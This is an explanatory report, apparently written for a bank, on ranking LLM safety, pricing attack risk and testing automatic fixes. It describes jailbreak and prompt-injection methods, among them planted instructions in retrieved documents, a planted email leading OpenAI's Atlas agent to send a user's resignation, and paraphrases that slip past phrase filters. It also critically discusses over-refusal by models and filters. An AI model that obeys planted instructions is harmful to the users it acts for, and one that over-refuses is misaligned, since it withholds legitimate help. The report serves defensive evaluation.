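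They chose these two judges partly because other models refused to grade some responses. Claude 3.5 Sonnet graded only 73% of one model's responses to HarmBench. Refusals like these could distort a ranking, since a model whose worst replies go ungraded may look safer than it is. The chosen judges could also bias the ranking, because HELM Safety ranks models from OpenAI and Meta, and Chouldechova and colleagues cite evidence that model judges favour their own output.

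A related Stanford leaderboard uses AIR-Bench, which has 5,694 prompts in 314 categories taken from regulations and company policies. Its score is the share of requests that a model appropriately refuses. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reproduces both sets of scores as of 31 May 2026. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology. The last column comes from a test in which the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, attacks models working as agents. Lower scores are better in that column.

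| Model | HELM Safety | AIR-Bench | Agent Red Teaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 Max (preview) | 0.98 | 0.86 | no score |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 41.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 44.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (preview) | 0.87 | 0.77 | 68.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 90.1 |
| GLM 5.1 | 0.81 | 0.94 | 75.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.80 | 0.78 | 90.9 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 90.9 |

Some of these scores are hard to believe. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.00 on BBQ, where guessing among the three options should get about a third of the answers right. Its predecessor scored 0.96 in earlier results published by the Future of Life Institute (2025). The most likely explanation is that Gemini gave its answers in a form the marking software didn't recognise. Gemini's published average of 0.87 is correct only if BBQ is left out. Including the zero would lower the average to 0.70 and move Gemini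 from joint fourth to seventh. Gemini's AIR-Bench average is also lower than all four of the category scores it is based on, so at least one of those figures is wrong.

DeepSeek's HELM Safety score fell from 0.87 to 0.80 between the two sets of results, mostly because its BBQ score fell from 0.97 to 0.49. Its HarmBench score rose from 0.47 to 0.68 with the newer model. A bank that cares about resistance to harmful requests, which HarmBench measures, would draw the wrong conclusion from the average.

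GLM 5.1, from the Chinese company Z.ai, comes first on AIR-Bench and sixth on HELM Safety. AIR-Bench rewards refusals, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. GLM 5.1 scored 0.46 on XSTest, the lowest of the eight models, which suggests that over-refusal helped it on AIR-Bench. Over-refusal can't be the whole explanation, though, because GLM 5.1 also had the lowest score on SimpleSafetyTests, where it should have refused every request.

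### Rankings of models under attack

HELM Safety's scores reflect ordinary refusals more than resistance to attack. Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* explains that HELM sends the harmful requests directly, while the original HarmBench applies 16 attack methods to them. The lab also marks the test as saturated, meaning scores are now too close to the maximum to distinguish the best models from one another.

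Model rankings can change when requests are modified to get past safeguards. In 2024, Kaiyom and colleagues ran nine models on HarmBench with plain requests and then with requests modified by an automated attack. Scores fell by about a quarter on average, but unevenly. Claude 3 Haiku dropped from second place to fourth, GPT-4 Turbo dropped from third to sixth, and GPT-4o mini rose from fourth to second. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first both times. These models are outdated, but the agent test in the table above shows a similar pattern for newer ones. Grok 4.3 ties with Gemini on HELM Safety but does far worse as an agent under attack.

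AILuminate's draft jailbreak benchmark measures how far a model's safety drops under attack. Buyers can't use it to choose a model, because MLCommons has so far tested only open-weight models and doesn't name them in its report. Ranking models by the drop alone would also be misleading, because a model whose failure rate rose from 40% to 42% would look more resilient than one whose rate rose from 1% to 5%.

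Companies that sell guardrails also publish leaderboards, and they have an interest in showing that models are insecure without guardrails. The leaderboard that the research nonprofit FAR.AI launched in July 2026 doesn't have the same conflict of interest, although it promotes FAR.AI's own proposed standard for safeguards. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes a test of four models on requests for help with chemical, biological, cyber and other attacks. The test used software that recombined parts of known jailbreaks and sent several hundred thousand prompts.

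The leaderboard estimates how much an attacker using the same software would have to spend to find a "universal" jailbreak, one that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. It doesn't report an attack success rate.

| Model | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | more than $14,000 (none found) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | more than $14,000 (none found) |
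| Gemini 3.1 Pro | less than $300 |
| Grok 4.5 | $58 across all domains, $24 for cyber |

Price is a sensible scale because it puts every model's attacker on the same budget, which avoids comparing one try with 392. However, the price may partly reflect what each developer charges for access. The $14,000 is only a lower bound, so the leaderboard can't show which of the two strongest models is safer. FAR.AI also says the figures assume a low-effort attacker. For some models, an expert could find about ten times as many universal jailbreaks.

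### Leaked prompts and changed models

Repeating the same procedure can produce an invalid comparison, and Chouldechova and colleagues give test-set leakage as an example. If a developer trains a new version of a model on a benchmark's prompts, its score will probably improve even if the model is no safer against other prompts. HELM Safety is exposed to this problem because its AnthropicRedTeam prompts have been public since 2022 and developers have already trained models on them.

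Leakage is hard to tell apart from progress. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025) recorded AIR-Bench scores of 0.40 for xAI's latest Grok and 0.48 for DeepSeek's latest model. By May 2026, the companies' latest models scored 0.77 and 0.78. Both companies may have made their models much safer, or they may have trained on prompts that resemble the test. A tester could check by writing new prompts of the same kind. If a model does much better on the old ones, leakage is a likely cause. Testers could also compare scores on AILuminate's public and private halves, if the two are equally difficult.

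Keeping prompts private helps, but testing a closed model means sending them to the developer's servers. Signatories to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI promise not to store or analyse data from external evaluations without permission. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside evaluators can ask it not to retain their data before a model's release, although this isn't always technically possible. The bank would have to negotiate its own terms.

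Developers can also change a model without renaming it. Kaiyom and colleagues stress that their 2024 result for Claude 3.5 Sonnet applies to the version of 20 June, not the one Anthropic released under the same name on 22 October. A developer may also adjust a hosted model or its filters without telling anyone. If the bank tests Model A in March and Model B in June, it may compare two versions that were never available at the same time. The bank should use dated versions where it can, test both models in the same week, and repeat a few prompts at the end to check whether anything has changed.

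Rankings of companies are especially prone to this because they combine evidence about several models. The Future of Life Institute's grades for xAI draw on documents about Grok 4.1, information on safeguards for Grok 4.2 and benchmark scores for Grok 4.3.

### The model and the finished chatbot

A ranking of bare models may not hold for the products that companies build with them. Stanford AIMS Lab's *SimpleSafetyTests* notes that HELM Safety runs its models without a system prompt, the standing instructions that a company like the bank would add. AILuminate can test both models alone and systems with guardrails, according to OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*. A ranking that mixes the two would reward companies for submitting a system with a filter.

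In another invented test, run without the bank's filter, Model A leaks records in 10% of responses and Model B in 4%. Model A copies account numbers exactly as they appear in the database, so the filter stops 90% of its leaks. Model B tends to spell the numbers out in words, and the filter stops only 25%. With the filter on, the chatbot leaks in 1% of responses with Model A and 3% with Model B, so the bank should choose Model A even though it leaked more in the test.

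Tests of bare models are still useful. A company that hasn't yet built its product has no other evidence, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the developer's filters. But the bank shouldn't make its final choice from a public ranking alone.

### When a gap is too large to explain away

Ranking models is still worthwhile despite these problems, because without shared tests, developers choose their own. Kaiyom and colleagues cite a survey that counted 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, of which developers had used only 12 to evaluate leading models by March 2024. A buyer comparing results from developers' own tests would face every problem that Chouldechova and colleagues describe, and would usually lack the information to notice. A fixed protocol at least gives every model the same prompts, judge and number of tries.

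We can also estimate how large a gap the remaining errors could produce. In the two-system example, the judge's TPR and FPR were both 14 points higher for System B than for System A. If the judge's error rates never differ between models by more than this, judge error can't create a gap of more than 14 points between two equally safe models, whatever their true failure rate. The differences can be larger in practice, as *Know Thy Judge* found when it changed the style of the responses. But on HarmBench, Qwen3.6 Max scored 0.99 and Mistral Large 3 scored 0.47, and judge error is unlikely to account for all of that 52-point gap. The top three HELM Safety averages are within two points of each other, so their order means very little.

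FAR.AI's results hold up well under the same kind of check. An attack counts as universal only if it works on more than three-quarters of requests, so a useless attack that scored 30% because of the judge's FPR wouldn't qualify. Missed failures are a greater worry. If the judge missed 30% of them, a perfect attack would score 70% and be left out, which could make the two strongest models look safer than they are. Judge error is much less likely to explain the hundreds of reliable jailbreaks that FAR.AI found for the two weakest. On this evidence, a bank that wanted to keep its chatbot from helping criminals would have good reason to prefer either of the two strongest models to Grok 4.5, but no reason to prefer one of those two to the other.

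## How are probe results turned into expected losses?

A failure rate doesn't tell the bank whether a fix is worth its price. For that it needs an estimate in money, and the simplest one multiplies three quantities:

expected yearly loss = attacks per year × chance that an attack succeeds × average loss per success

Probing estimates only the chance that an attack succeeds. The number of attacks per year, or frequency, has to come from the bank's logs, other companies' incidents or someone's judgement. The loss from each successful attack, or severity, includes the cost of investigating a leak, compensating customers and paying fines.

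### Twelve successes in 50, then none

In an invented example, 12 of 50 attacks on the bank's chatbot succeed before a fix, and none of 50 succeed after it. If the bank entered 0% for the fixed chatbot, the expected loss would be zero, although by the rule of three the true failure rate could still be about 6%. Laplace's rule of succession avoids the zero. If s of n attacks succeed, it estimates the chance of success as

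(s + 1) / (n + 2)

This gives 13/52, or 25%, before the fix and 1/52, or 1.9%, after it. The rule starts from the assumption that every rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely, updates that assumption with the test results, and takes the average. This is the same as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the test results.

When no attack succeeds, the estimate depends only on the number of attempts. If 500 attacks had all failed, the rule would give 0.2% for the same chatbot, so the 1.9% partly reflects how few attacks the bank tried. The rule also doesn't correct for a judge's mistakes or for repeated responses to the same prompt.

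Suppose a successful attack costs the bank $120,000 on average and the fix costs $40,000 a year. The fix then reduces the expected loss per attempted attack from $30,000 to about $2,300, a saving of about $27,700.

| Attacks per year | Expected saving | Saving minus cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $27,700 | −$12,300 |
| 2 | $55,400 | +$15,400 |
| 3 | $83,100 | +$43,100 |

The fix loses money if there is one attack a year and pays for itself if there are two or three. The decision therefore depends on how many attacks the bank should expect each year, which its 100 test attacks don't measure.

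The bank also has to count real attacks in the same unit as test attacks. Each test attack was a single attempt, but a thief may try ten times. If his attempts are independent and he stops at the first success, his chance of success is 94% before the fix and 18% after it. The fix saves about $92,000 per thief, so one thief a year is enough to justify it.

### How bad could a bad year be?

An average doesn't show how large the losses could get. To find out, the bank can run a Monte Carlo simulation, which generates thousands of imaginary years. For each year, software randomly draws the number of attacks, whether each one succeeds and the loss from each success, then adds up the losses. A loss exceedance curve then shows, for every amount L, the share of years in which the total loss was greater than L.

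To draw the losses, the software needs a distribution. A triangular distribution requires only a minimum, a most likely value and a maximum, and its mean is the average of the three. The bank's $120,000 could come from a minimum of $10,000, a most likely loss of $50,000 and a maximum of $300,000. In a year with exactly one attack, the loss exceedance curve would include these points:

| Loss greater than | Before the fix | After the fix |
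|---|---|---|
| $0 | 25% | 1.9% |
| $100,000 | 13.8% | 1.1% |
| $200,000 | 3.4% | 0.3% |

The bank could calculate this table by hand. Simulation becomes useful when the number of attacks varies and several losses can fall in the same year. The bank should also vary the success rate between simulated years, because it doesn't know the true rate. Suppose it expects 100 attacks a year after the fix. If it uses a rate of 1.9% in every simulated year, the chance of six or more successes is 1.3%. If it instead draws each year's rate from the range that Laplace's rule averages over, the chance is 8%. Both versions average 1.9 successes a year, but the fixed rate makes a very bad year look much less likely.

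### A document service on DeepSeek-R1

In *Quantifying Return on Security Controls in LLM Systems*, Moulton, O'Brien and Hastings (2025) applied most of this chain to a working system. They built a service that searches a collection of documents and passes relevant text to a language model, which answers the user's question. The documents contained 100,000 lines of made-up names and social security numbers. The model was a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, far weaker than current frontier models.

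The researchers used garak to attack the service in five ways. They wrote their own probe for leaks of personal data and used garak's standard probes for the other four: instructions planted in retrieved text, instructions typed directly by the attacker, prompts meant to make the model repeat given text ("divergence"), and prompts written by an attacking model.

They ran the attacks without protection and then with each of three controls. Access control blocked the documents from retrieval. Redaction used Microsoft's Presidio software to replace names and other sensitive details before the text reached the model. NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails checked each finished reply against a set of rules. The table shows how many attacks succeeded.

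| Attack class | Attempts | No control | Access control | Redaction | NeMo Guardrails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Planted instructions | 160 | 160 | 18 | 160 | 160 |
| Direct instructions | 500 | 500 | 0 | 500 | 500 |
| Divergence | 180 | 138 | 146 | 138 | 143 |
| Attacking model | 25 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Moulton and colleagues converted these counts into probabilities with Laplace's rule and gave each class a triangular loss distribution. They then ran 10,000 simulations per class. Each run simulated one attack and drew a loss from the distribution if the attack succeeded. This produced the following expected losses.

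| Attack class | Loss per success (minimum / most likely / maximum) | No control | Access control | Redaction | NeMo Guardrails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data | $5,000 / $50,000 / $500,000 | $181,223 | $3,157 | $3,685 | $180,077 |
| Planted instructions | $1,000 / $20,000 / $200,000 | $73,310 | $8,856 | $73,043 | $73,048 |
| Direct instructions | $1,000 / $10,000 / $150,000 | $53,718 | $94 | $53,682 | $53,613 |
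| Divergence | $100 / $1,000 / $10,000 | $2,863 | $3,021 | $2,807 | $2,894 |
| Attacking model | $500 / $5,000 / $100,000 | $2,598 | $3,838 | $1,208 | $2,624 |
| Total | | $313,712 | $18,966 | $134,425 | $312,256 |

Finally, they calculated each control's "return on control" by dividing its reduction in expected loss by its yearly cost, which they set at $30,000 for all three. The return was 9.83 for access control, 5.97 for redaction and 0.05 for NeMo Guardrails, so each dollar spent on access control would prevent $9.83 of expected losses.

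### How far to trust the 9.83

The calculation leaves out attack frequency. The $313,712 is the expected loss from one attack of each class, while the $30,000 is a cost per year, so the return of 9.83 holds only if the service faces each class of attack once a year. The return would be about 98 with ten attacks of each class a year, but only about 0.5 with one of each every 20 years, in which case access control would cost more than it saved.

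The savings also depend on the mix of attacks. About 60% of access control's saving comes from leaks of personal data, which redaction stopped equally well. These results give a company worried only about such leaks no reason to prefer access control.

The small positive return for NeMo Guardrails is based on a reported saving of $1,456, which must come from random variation between simulation runs. The guardrails didn't reduce the number of successful attacks in any class, and successes in the divergence class rose from 138 to 143. A hand calculation, multiplying the probabilities by the average losses, gives an expected loss about $100 higher with the guardrails than without. Random variation also explains why access control and redaction have different expected losses for personal data, although both stopped all 50 attacks.

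This is a poor result for one configuration of NeMo Guardrails on one small model. Moulton and colleagues say more tuning, broader rules or checks at an earlier stage might work better.

The result for access control is probably too favourable. The researchers modelled it by making the personal data unavailable to every request, so they didn't test whether an attacker could get around the access rules or whether authorised users could still get answers. The return on control also leaves out the loss of useful answers. A bank that cut its chatbot off from all account records would prevent leaks, but customers could no longer ask it about their accounts.

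It is also unclear why blocking documents would reduce successful direct instructions from 500 to 0, since the attacker types them himself. Direct instructions account for almost $54,000 of the saving. Moulton and colleagues attribute the drop to limits on what reaches the model, but a detector that reacted to something in the retrieved text could produce the same pattern. Someone would have to read the transcripts to find out.

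The dollar amounts are the weakest part of the calculation. Moulton and colleagues say they took the loss distributions from IBM's 2024 report on data breaches, but they don't show how they got from the report to figures such as a most likely loss of $1,000 when a model repeats text. They also simplify by giving each control the same cost, $30,000 a year, to isolate its effect on losses. If access control cost $60,000 a year and redaction $30,000, redaction would have the higher return.

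### Scoring attack paths instead of losses

garak sends its prompts straight to the target, so it doesn't measure how hard it would be for an attacker to get that far. Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026), in *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, score the whole route to the attacker's goal, using a fictional medical assistant as their example. They draw a tree with a goal at the top, such as manipulating medical advice, and the steps that lead to it below. They then score each step with CVSS.

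CVSS calculates how easy a software flaw is to exploit from four factors: whether the attacker can work remotely, how complex the attack is, what privileges it needs, and whether another person has to do something. For a remote, simple attack that needs no privileges and no help, the score is

8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 3.89

If the attack is complex, 0.77 becomes 0.44 and the score falls to 2.22. Nagaraja and Bahsi borrow most of these ratings from known flaws in other software that resemble each step.

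To inject a malicious prompt, an attacker first has to control what reaches the model. The tree lists five ways to do this, including stealing a password and infecting a user's computer. The attacker will choose the easiest, so the method uses the highest of the five scores, which is 3.89. The injection also scores 3.89. The attacker has to complete both steps, so the path gets the lower of the two scores. Adding 3.60 for the impact on patients and rounding up gives 7.5 out of 10.

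The researchers then changed the ratings to represent various controls and recalculated the score.

| Controls | Score | Cost level (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5 | none |
| Tie sessions to trusted devices | 6.5 | 3 |
| Guardrails on prompts | 5.9 | 1 to 3 |
| Protect all five ways in | 5.3 | 2 to 3 |
| Protect all five ways in and require human approval | 5.3 | 2 to 4 |

A team can use this method before it has built anything to test. The method also covers stolen passwords and infected computers, which a scanner like garak doesn't, and shows why protecting one of the five entry points achieves little when the attacker can use another.

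But none of these scores comes from an attack on a real system. Nagaraja and Bahsi assume that guardrails make an injection complex, so a guardrail that stopped nothing would still lower the score to 5.9. NeMo Guardrails is a different type of guardrail, but its result in the DeepSeek-R1 test shows that such an assumption needs checking.

The scores also don't translate into money. A drop from 7.5 to 5.3 doesn't mean that expected losses fall by 29%, and the cost levels only rank the controls. Taking the lower score for a path also understates the benefit of layered defences. If an attacker has a 10% chance of getting in and then a 10% chance of a successful injection, the chance of both is 1%, and lowering either figure would reduce it further. In the table, though, human approval adds nothing once the bank's hospital equivalent has protected all five ways in.

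The researchers scored 15 branches before adding controls, and 13 came out at exactly 7.5. They explain that most branches involve remote, simple attacks with one serious consequence, and that CVSS has few values for each factor. They recommend paying more attention to how much a control lowers the score than to the score itself. The bank could use such a tree to decide what to test, but it would still need test results, attack frequencies and costs to decide what to buy.

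### Insurance based on red-team tests

An insurer needs the same three quantities as the bank because the premium has to cover expected claims, expenses and a margin for error. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that launched in July 2025, offers AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, along with audits against it and liability cover. Insurance Journal (2025) described the audits as a way to find vulnerabilities and quantify risk before a company deploys an agent.

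The July 2026 release of AIUC-1 has 51 active requirements, some of them optional. Many concern policies and safeguards, such as limits on the data an agent can reach. Five require outside experts to test the agent at least every three months for harmful replies, replies outside its purpose, invented facts, unsafe use of tools, and other risks specific to the customer. None of the requirements includes a maximum failure rate.

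ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents, announced that it was the first company to have an insurance policy based on AIUC-1 certification. It said its agents had gone through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories, and cited an agent giving a customer incorrect information as an example of a risk that companies can now insure. The newsletter Why You Should Join, in a promotional profile of AIUC, says the insurance covers losses from invented facts, data leaks, intellectual property problems, harmful or defamatory replies, and faulty tool actions. The actual protection depends on the policy's limits and exclusions, but ElevenLabs didn't publish these, the premium, or the number of failed tests.

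The number of tests is a poor guide to the price of the risk. The 5,835 tests average about 417 per category. If an agent passed all 417 in one category, Laplace's rule would put its failure rate at about 0.24%. An insurer would then expect two or three successful attacks a year if the agent faced 1,000 attacks, and about 240 if it faced 100,000. The insurer would also need to know how much each successful attack costs.

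Past claims would normally supply those figures. The Cognitive Revolution's *Underwriting Superintelligence*, an interview with AIUC, says red-team data help price risks for which historical loss data are "limited or non-existent". In Fortune (2025), AIUC co-founder Rune Kvist compared the company's role to independent crash testing. Car insurers, however, can check crash-test results against claims from a vast number of accidents. AIUC and ElevenLabs have published no comparable evidence that agents with better test results cause smaller losses, so outsiders can't tell whether the premiums match the risk.

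Insurers may also face many claims at once. For example, an insurer might cover 1,000 agents that each have a 1% chance of causing a $1 million claim in a year. Its expected loss is $10 million. If the failures are independent, the chance of more than 20 claims is below 0.2%. But if all the agents use the same model and one new jailbreak works on all of them, there could be a 1% chance of 1,000 claims, or $1 billion. Testing each agent separately wouldn't distinguish between these cases.

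AIUC raised a similar concern in *Response to Consultation*, its July 2026 submission to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. AIUC recommended that financial institutions track their dependence on shared models and providers, and classify AI incidents in a common way. Such records could eventually give insurers the loss data they lack.

### Who pays if the tests are wrong?

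AIUC has a financial interest in the certificates. Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. It also accredits the outside auditors, and the company seeking certification chooses and pays one of them. Zeltser compares this with credit rating agencies, which took fees from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

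AIUC's founders reply that they have a reason to be strict, because AIUC would directly bear losses on certified agents. This argument is weaker if another company pays the claims. According to Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained*, which cites media reports, AIUC isn't a licensed insurer. A partner insurer issues the policies and pays claims, while AIUC sets the price and earns a commission. Mindgard sells AI security testing, so it isn't a neutral source. If its account is right, AIUC's direct losses may be small, but the insurer would have good reason to end the partnership if it lost money on certified agents.

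A certificate also covers a particular system. AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that certification neither guarantees safety nor transfers responsibility. If the bank bought a certified voice agent and connected it to customer accounts, it would have to test that combination itself. It should also ask the insurer whether the policy still applies if the model, instructions or tools change.

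## How does automatic mitigation work, and how is it tested?

In automatic mitigation, software uses test findings to generate or apply a fix, without a person designing each change. People still choose the goal and usually approve the result. Suppose the bank's probe for joint accounts shows that the chatbot sometimes mentions the other holder's private overdraft. Software could then rewrite the chatbot's instructions, train a filter, or train the model further. It could also repeat the process, using an attacking model to look for new failures after every fix.

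### Rewriting the instructions

The quickest fix is to change the chatbot's instructions. Software sends the current instructions and the transcripts of the failures to a language model and asks for a better version. It then reruns the probes, keeps the new version if fewer attacks succeed, and repeats until the success rate of the attacks stops falling. The bank can do this with a rented model because it needs access only to its own instructions. It can also reverse a bad change within minutes.

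Instructions influence the model but don't guarantee its behaviour, because the attacker's text goes into the same model, which may follow that text instead. When crowdworkers attacked Anthropic's models in 2022, a prompt full of examples of good behaviour made no discernible difference.

### Training a filter from written rules

A guardrail works outside the model, so it can block a reply even when the model fails to follow its instructions. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic generates one, starting from a "constitution", a plain-language list of allowed and forbidden content. For chemical weapons, the list allows explanations of high-school chemistry and forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals.

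A language model without safety training then writes requests and replies in every category. Software translates and paraphrases these examples and rewrites them in the style of known jailbreaks, and a model generates new attacks. The researchers use all of these examples, along with harmless text, to train two classifiers. One checks the user's request, while the other checks the reply as the model writes it and stops the reply if the estimated chance of harm passes a threshold. When testers find a gap, the team can add a category or a type of variation, generate new examples and retrain.

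The bank's constitution could allow the chatbot to discuss a joint balance but forbid it to mention the other holder's private accounts. However, the filter would also need the logged-in customer's identity to determine whether an overdraft mentioned in a reply is theirs or their spouse's. A filter that checks only replies also can't undo a payment the chatbot has already made.

### Training the model on its failures

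Further training changes the model itself. In a simple version, software pairs each prompt that caused a failure with the reply the model should have given, and trains the model on these pairs. It can also train the model to prefer a good reply over a bad one to the same prompt. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) presents an agent that carries out such training with little human involvement, and reports that the agent reduced sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), political bias and one type of jailbreak.

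Unlike a filter, a better-trained model doesn't need an extra check on every conversation. But the bank would need access to the model's parameters, or a supplier that offers training, and it would have to repeat the training whenever it changed models. Training that reduces one failure can also make another worse, as Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) warn in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*.

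### An attacker that learns from each attempt

A fix based on one scan addresses only the failures that scan found, but repeating the scan and fix in a loop can find new ones. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes such a loop for the Atlas browser's agent, which can read web pages and email, click, and type on a user's behalf.

The attacker is a language model that OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning, so it learns from its successes and failures. It drafts a planted instruction and sends it to a simulator, which returns the reasoning and actions the agent would produce. The attacker revises the draft several times before finalizing it. OpenAI then trains a new version of the agent against the best attacks and uses the transcripts to improve the monitoring and instructions around the agent. The attacker can then attack the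 new version.

In one attack this process found, a planted email led the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI says the attacker found strategies that hadn't appeared in its human red-teaming or in outside reports. The company also says it had already shipped a retrained agent to all Atlas users. The attacker can see the agent's private reasoning, which gives it an advantage over criminals, who can't.

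However, OpenAI gives no success rates from before or after the update, so outsiders can't tell how much safer Atlas became. An attacker that learns may also keep using one pattern that works, as DeepMind's did in 2022, and not explore others. OpenAI considers prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

### What happens to excessive access?

None of these methods limits the damage the chatbot could do if it fails. If its lookup tool returns any customer's records on request, better instructions, filters and training may make a leak less likely, but the chatbot can still access every customer's records. To remove the risk, the bank has to change the tool so that it returns only the logged-in customer's records. Software could suggest this change, but someone has to decide what access the chatbot needs. OpenAI similarly recommends that Atlas users stay logged out of websites when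 a task doesn't require an account.

In *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?*, Maiorano (2026) tested how different defences affect different threats. The experiment used four small web services that imitate a chatbot but contain no language model. One had no defences. Another blocked messages that contained phrases from known attacks. A third capped reply length, permitted only one model and accepted at most five requests a second. The last combined these defences, required a login to view the chatbot's tools, and removed passwords and personal data from messages.

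A scanner sent 17 attack templates from five categories in OWASP's 2025 Top 10. The table shows how many signs of vulnerability it found.

| Category | No defences | Phrase filter | Usage limits | All defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Disclosure of sensitive information | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Excessive agency | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Leaked system instructions | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
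| Unlimited consumption | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Excessive agency here means that the service showed its tools to anyone who asked. Maiorano concludes that fixing this problem requires the full set of defences. The login requirement alone would probably have been enough, but the experiment didn't test it separately.

The zeros under usage limits are misleading, because these limits don't check what a message says. The scanner sent requests so quickly that the service started rejecting all of them, including the jailbreaks. Someone typing jailbreaks by hand would never reach five requests a second, so the limits wouldn't stop them. Maiorano notes this effect and warns that if a company later relaxes its rate limit, it could bring back a leak it thought it had fixed.

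In a second test, Maiorano used a longer list of 60 templates, sent them slowly enough to stay under the limit, and had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash write five paraphrases of each. The phrase filter, which had eliminated every jailbreak finding on the first list, blocked only 4 of 20 jailbreaks in their original wording (20%) and 5 of 100 paraphrases (5%). Of the attempts to extract the system's instructions, it blocked 2 of 8 originals and none of 40 paraphrases.

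The size of the drop is less certain. The counts are small, and Maiorano told Gemini to avoid the original trigger words, so a filter that searches for those words was almost certain to do worse. Maiorano also says that usage limits resist paraphrasing, but in this test they blocked 0% of attacks before and after paraphrasing, so their block rate could not have fallen.

The paper also reports that putting a real Gemini model behind the full defences didn't increase the share of blocked attacks. But the test counted only a fixed refusal phrase or an error code as a block, so it may have missed refusals in Gemini's own words.

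### Retesting with attacks held back

If the bank builds a fix from a list of successful attacks and then reruns that list, the fix will look better than it is. This is partly because the chatbot's replies vary, so some prompts that worked once will fail a single retest even if nobody has changed the chatbot. The bank can avoid this error by running all the prompts, including those that failed the first time, on both the old and new versions.

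A more serious problem is that the fix may suit only the attacks on the list. Suppose the bank has collected attacks from ten families, where a family is a group of attacks that use the same technique, such as role play or translation. It builds a filter from eight families and holds back the other two. These results are invented:

| Attacks in the retest | Success rate before | Success rate after |
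|---|---|---|
| The prompts used to build the filter | 30% | 1% |
| New prompts from the same eight families | 30% | 6% |
| Prompts from the two held-back families | 30% | 21% |

A manager who sees only the first row will think the problem is almost solved. The second row better shows how a thief would fare writing his own prompts with familiar techniques, and the third how he would fare with a technique the bank didn't include. If the bank had instead held back a random fifth of its prompts, all ten families would have appeared in the training set, and the bank would not have discovered the 21%.

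Researchers differ in what they keep out of the training data for testing. Sharma and colleagues tested their later classifiers on 5,681 jailbreak attempts that used techniques and text variations absent from the training data. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested individual components of the successor to those classifiers, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, on attacks by people whose attempts were not in the training data. They then used the same attacks to choose the weights for combining two classifiers, which slightly weakened the test, although equal weights worked almost as well.

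A held-back set also becomes less reliable with reuse. If the bank's engineers look at the 21%, adjust the filter and test again, they are now using those two families to build the filter as well. And because the set is fixed, it doesn't include the new attacks that real attackers typically develop once they meet a defence.

### A thousand refusals to stop 27 attacks

A filter can also block legitimate requests. As an invented example, suppose the bank's chatbot receives 100,000 legitimate requests and 100 attacks a day. Without a filter, 30 attacks succeed. With one, 3 succeed, but the filter also blocks 1% of legitimate requests. The bank refuses 1,000 legitimate requests a day to prevent 27 successful attacks, or about 37 for each attack prevented.

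This filter is worth having only if a successful attack does more harm than refusing 37 legitimate requests. That is almost certainly true if the attack leaks records, but probably not if it only makes a chatbot swear at a prankster. The filter is harder to justify when attacks are rare, because with one attack a day instead of 100, it would refuse about 3,700 legitimate requests for each successful attack it prevented.

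Some customers can face a much higher rate of wrong refusals than the 1% average. If 2,000 of the daily requests come from people asking about fraud, and half of the wrong refusals fall on them, the chatbot wrongly refuses a quarter of those requests. Some of these customers may be fraud victims who need help quickly. Similarly, Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers increased wrong refusals more noticeably for questions about chemistry.

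Testing a filter therefore requires a large sample of ordinary requests as well as attacks. The bank could also send suspicious requests to a second, more accurate check or to an employee instead of refusing them immediately.

### Constitutional Classifiers under attack

Anthropic's classifiers are among the most heavily tested automatically generated guardrails. For the first test, the company invited 405 people to attack a prototype guarding Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, and about 183 actively participated. They tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that got detailed answers to all ten. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the testers spent more than 3,000 hours on the attacks.

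None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. One appeared to succeed because a fault in the software around the classifier let through up to 128 tokens (short pieces of text) after the classifier had flagged a reply. A scan of the classifier alone would have missed this fault.

The prototype also refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Anthropic's Claude.ai website. At the bank, that would be 44,000 refusals a day. The result shows that a strict filter can withstand a lot of effort to get past it, but few companies could use one that strict.

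The researchers then built a more practical version for chemical weapons. It reduced the success rate of the held-back attacks from 86% to 4.4%. The starting rate was high because the researchers had removed attacks that didn't work on a model without safety training. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, the new version refused 19 more than before, an increase of 0.38 percentage points that wasn't statistically significant. It also increased computing costs by 23.7%.

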